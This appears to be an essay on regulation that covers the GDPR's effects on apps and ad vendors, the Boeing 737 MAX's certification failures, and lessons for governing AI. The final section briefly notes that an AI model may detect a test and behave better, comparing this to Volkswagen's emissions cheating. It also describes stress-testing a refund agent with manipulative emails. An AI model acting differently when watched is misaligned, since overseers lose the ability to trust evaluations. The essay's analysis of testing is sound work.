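The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, covers almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data. App developers had to ask permission before using that data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and delete it. Apps became less intrusive as a result, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

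The GDPR may also have had large economic costs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The paper concludes that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, it estimates that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

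Most of the apps that vanished had few users, but the drop in new apps could matter more because developers can't easily predict which will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes popular, cutting launches from 100,000 to 50,000 would reduce the number of popular apps from 100 to 50, assuming the law discourages good and bad ideas equally.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had probably overestimated the exits, because it lacked a comparison group that the law did not affect. Apps disappear from the Play Store for many reasons, and Google was changing its own rules. From August 2018, for example, it required new apps to support a recent version of Android. The timing makes it plausible that the GDPR discouraged some developers, but the estimate of one-third is too uncertain to use as a measure of the apps lost to privacy regulation.

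Studies with a comparison group also found drawbacks. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that young technology firms in the EU raised less venture funding after the law took effect, relative to American ones.

Websites' use of outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, changed only briefly. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading sites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, including Google's, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, and the effect lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

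The law's rules on consent worked in much the same way. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8 per cent met three basic legal conditions. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, so websites had a strong commercial reason to hide it. France's privacy regulator then fined Google €150 million under related cookie rules, because users could accept tracking with one click but needed several to refuse it. The general right to refuse had existed for years, but Google did not begin adding a "Reject all" button across Europe until a few months after the fine.

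### The 737 MAX: a rule that rewarded silence

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of an existing plane. It responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Airlines could then use the pilots they already had, and Boeing promised that those pilots would not need expensive flight simulator training. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. Southwest later ordered about 280 of the planes, so the requirement could have cost Boeing about $280 million in discounts to Southwest alone.

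The 737 MAX's new engines sat further forward and made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Safety rules did not allow that change in handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The rules on training, however, gave Boeing a reason not to draw attention to the software.

Congressional investigators found minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training. The employees decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and airline pilots moved from the old 737 to the MAX after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS.

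By then Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. The original version could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The final version could also act at low speed, move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees, and do so repeatedly. It relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to work out why. An alert meant to warn them when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes, because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional extra.

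Certification could have caught this at several points:

- The MAX was the twelfth version of the 737, and the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate (House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020)). This directed attention to what Boeing said had changed.
- The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the five main factors in the committee's findings, along with production pressure and concealment.
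- The FAA officials who decided on training did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled them.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a fault within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March. The House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, and also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)).

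Regulators around the world grounded the plane. Before letting it fly again 20 months later, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors, act only once each time it was triggered, and never overpower the pilots. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 70 times the discount it might have owed Southwest. Even a company that cared only about profit should have told the pilots about MCAS. But in 2011 Boeing could put a price on simulator training, while the chance of a crash was uncertain and easy to underestimate.

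### What carries over to AI

| Rule | Can anyone measure the property? | Who outside the company checks? | Is failure visible? | Does the product change faster than the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusing credit | Partly, since tests of an explanation can disagree | Regulators and each applicant, with limited information | Seldom | No |
| Stability control and crash ratings | Yes | NHTSA and the insurers' institute | Yes, in crash records | No |
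| EU data protection law | Partly | Regulators, who can examine few sites closely | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | Yes, but Boeing relied on wrong assumptions | The FAA, partly through Boeing's own staff | Only after a crash | No |
| Current frontier AI laws | Spending limits yes, honest reasoning poorly | Some outside evaluators | Often not | Yes |

Controls on what an AI agent can do are the closest match to stability control. A tester can give the clothing shop's refund agent a $200 limit, send it a thousand emails designed to make it pay more, and count the failures. The limit sits outside the model, so the test would still be useful after the developer replaced the model. Whether an agent will stop when told to is harder to test, because the model may detect the test and behave better. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and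 turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the open road, and AI regulators will probably need unannounced checks of systems in ordinary use.

The crash ratings also show that a test can produce narrow gains. Just as some carmakers reinforced only the side of the car that was tested, a developer that trains a model against published tests for cheating may prevent only the kinds of cheating those tests cover. Evaluators can reduce this problem by changing the tests often and keeping some of them secret.

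Readable reasoning is more like the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. If the law required the shop to give a specific and accurate reason for refusing to refund the boots, the shop could not safely copy whatever its language model wrote, and it would be safer to use a scorecard to make the decision. A duty to explain decisions to customers could therefore change the system's design without an explicit interpretability requirement, at least where a decision rests on a few factors.

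Google initially argued that its existing safety evaluations covered the updated Deep Think mode, which resembles Boeing's use of an amended certificate. Google's argument may have been reasonable, but a company's own description of a change should carry less weight the more the company saves by calling the change minor. A regulator could instead require new tests whenever a model's measured abilities rise by a set amount.

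The speed of AI development is the hardest difference to deal with. Stability control had been on sale for ten years when NHTSA wrote its rule, and it became mandatory on every new car five years later. In that time, a frontier developer would replace its best model many times. But the credit rule has lasted half a century, through the change from paper scorecards to neural networks, because it specifies what a refused applicant must receive and lets the lender choose the technique.
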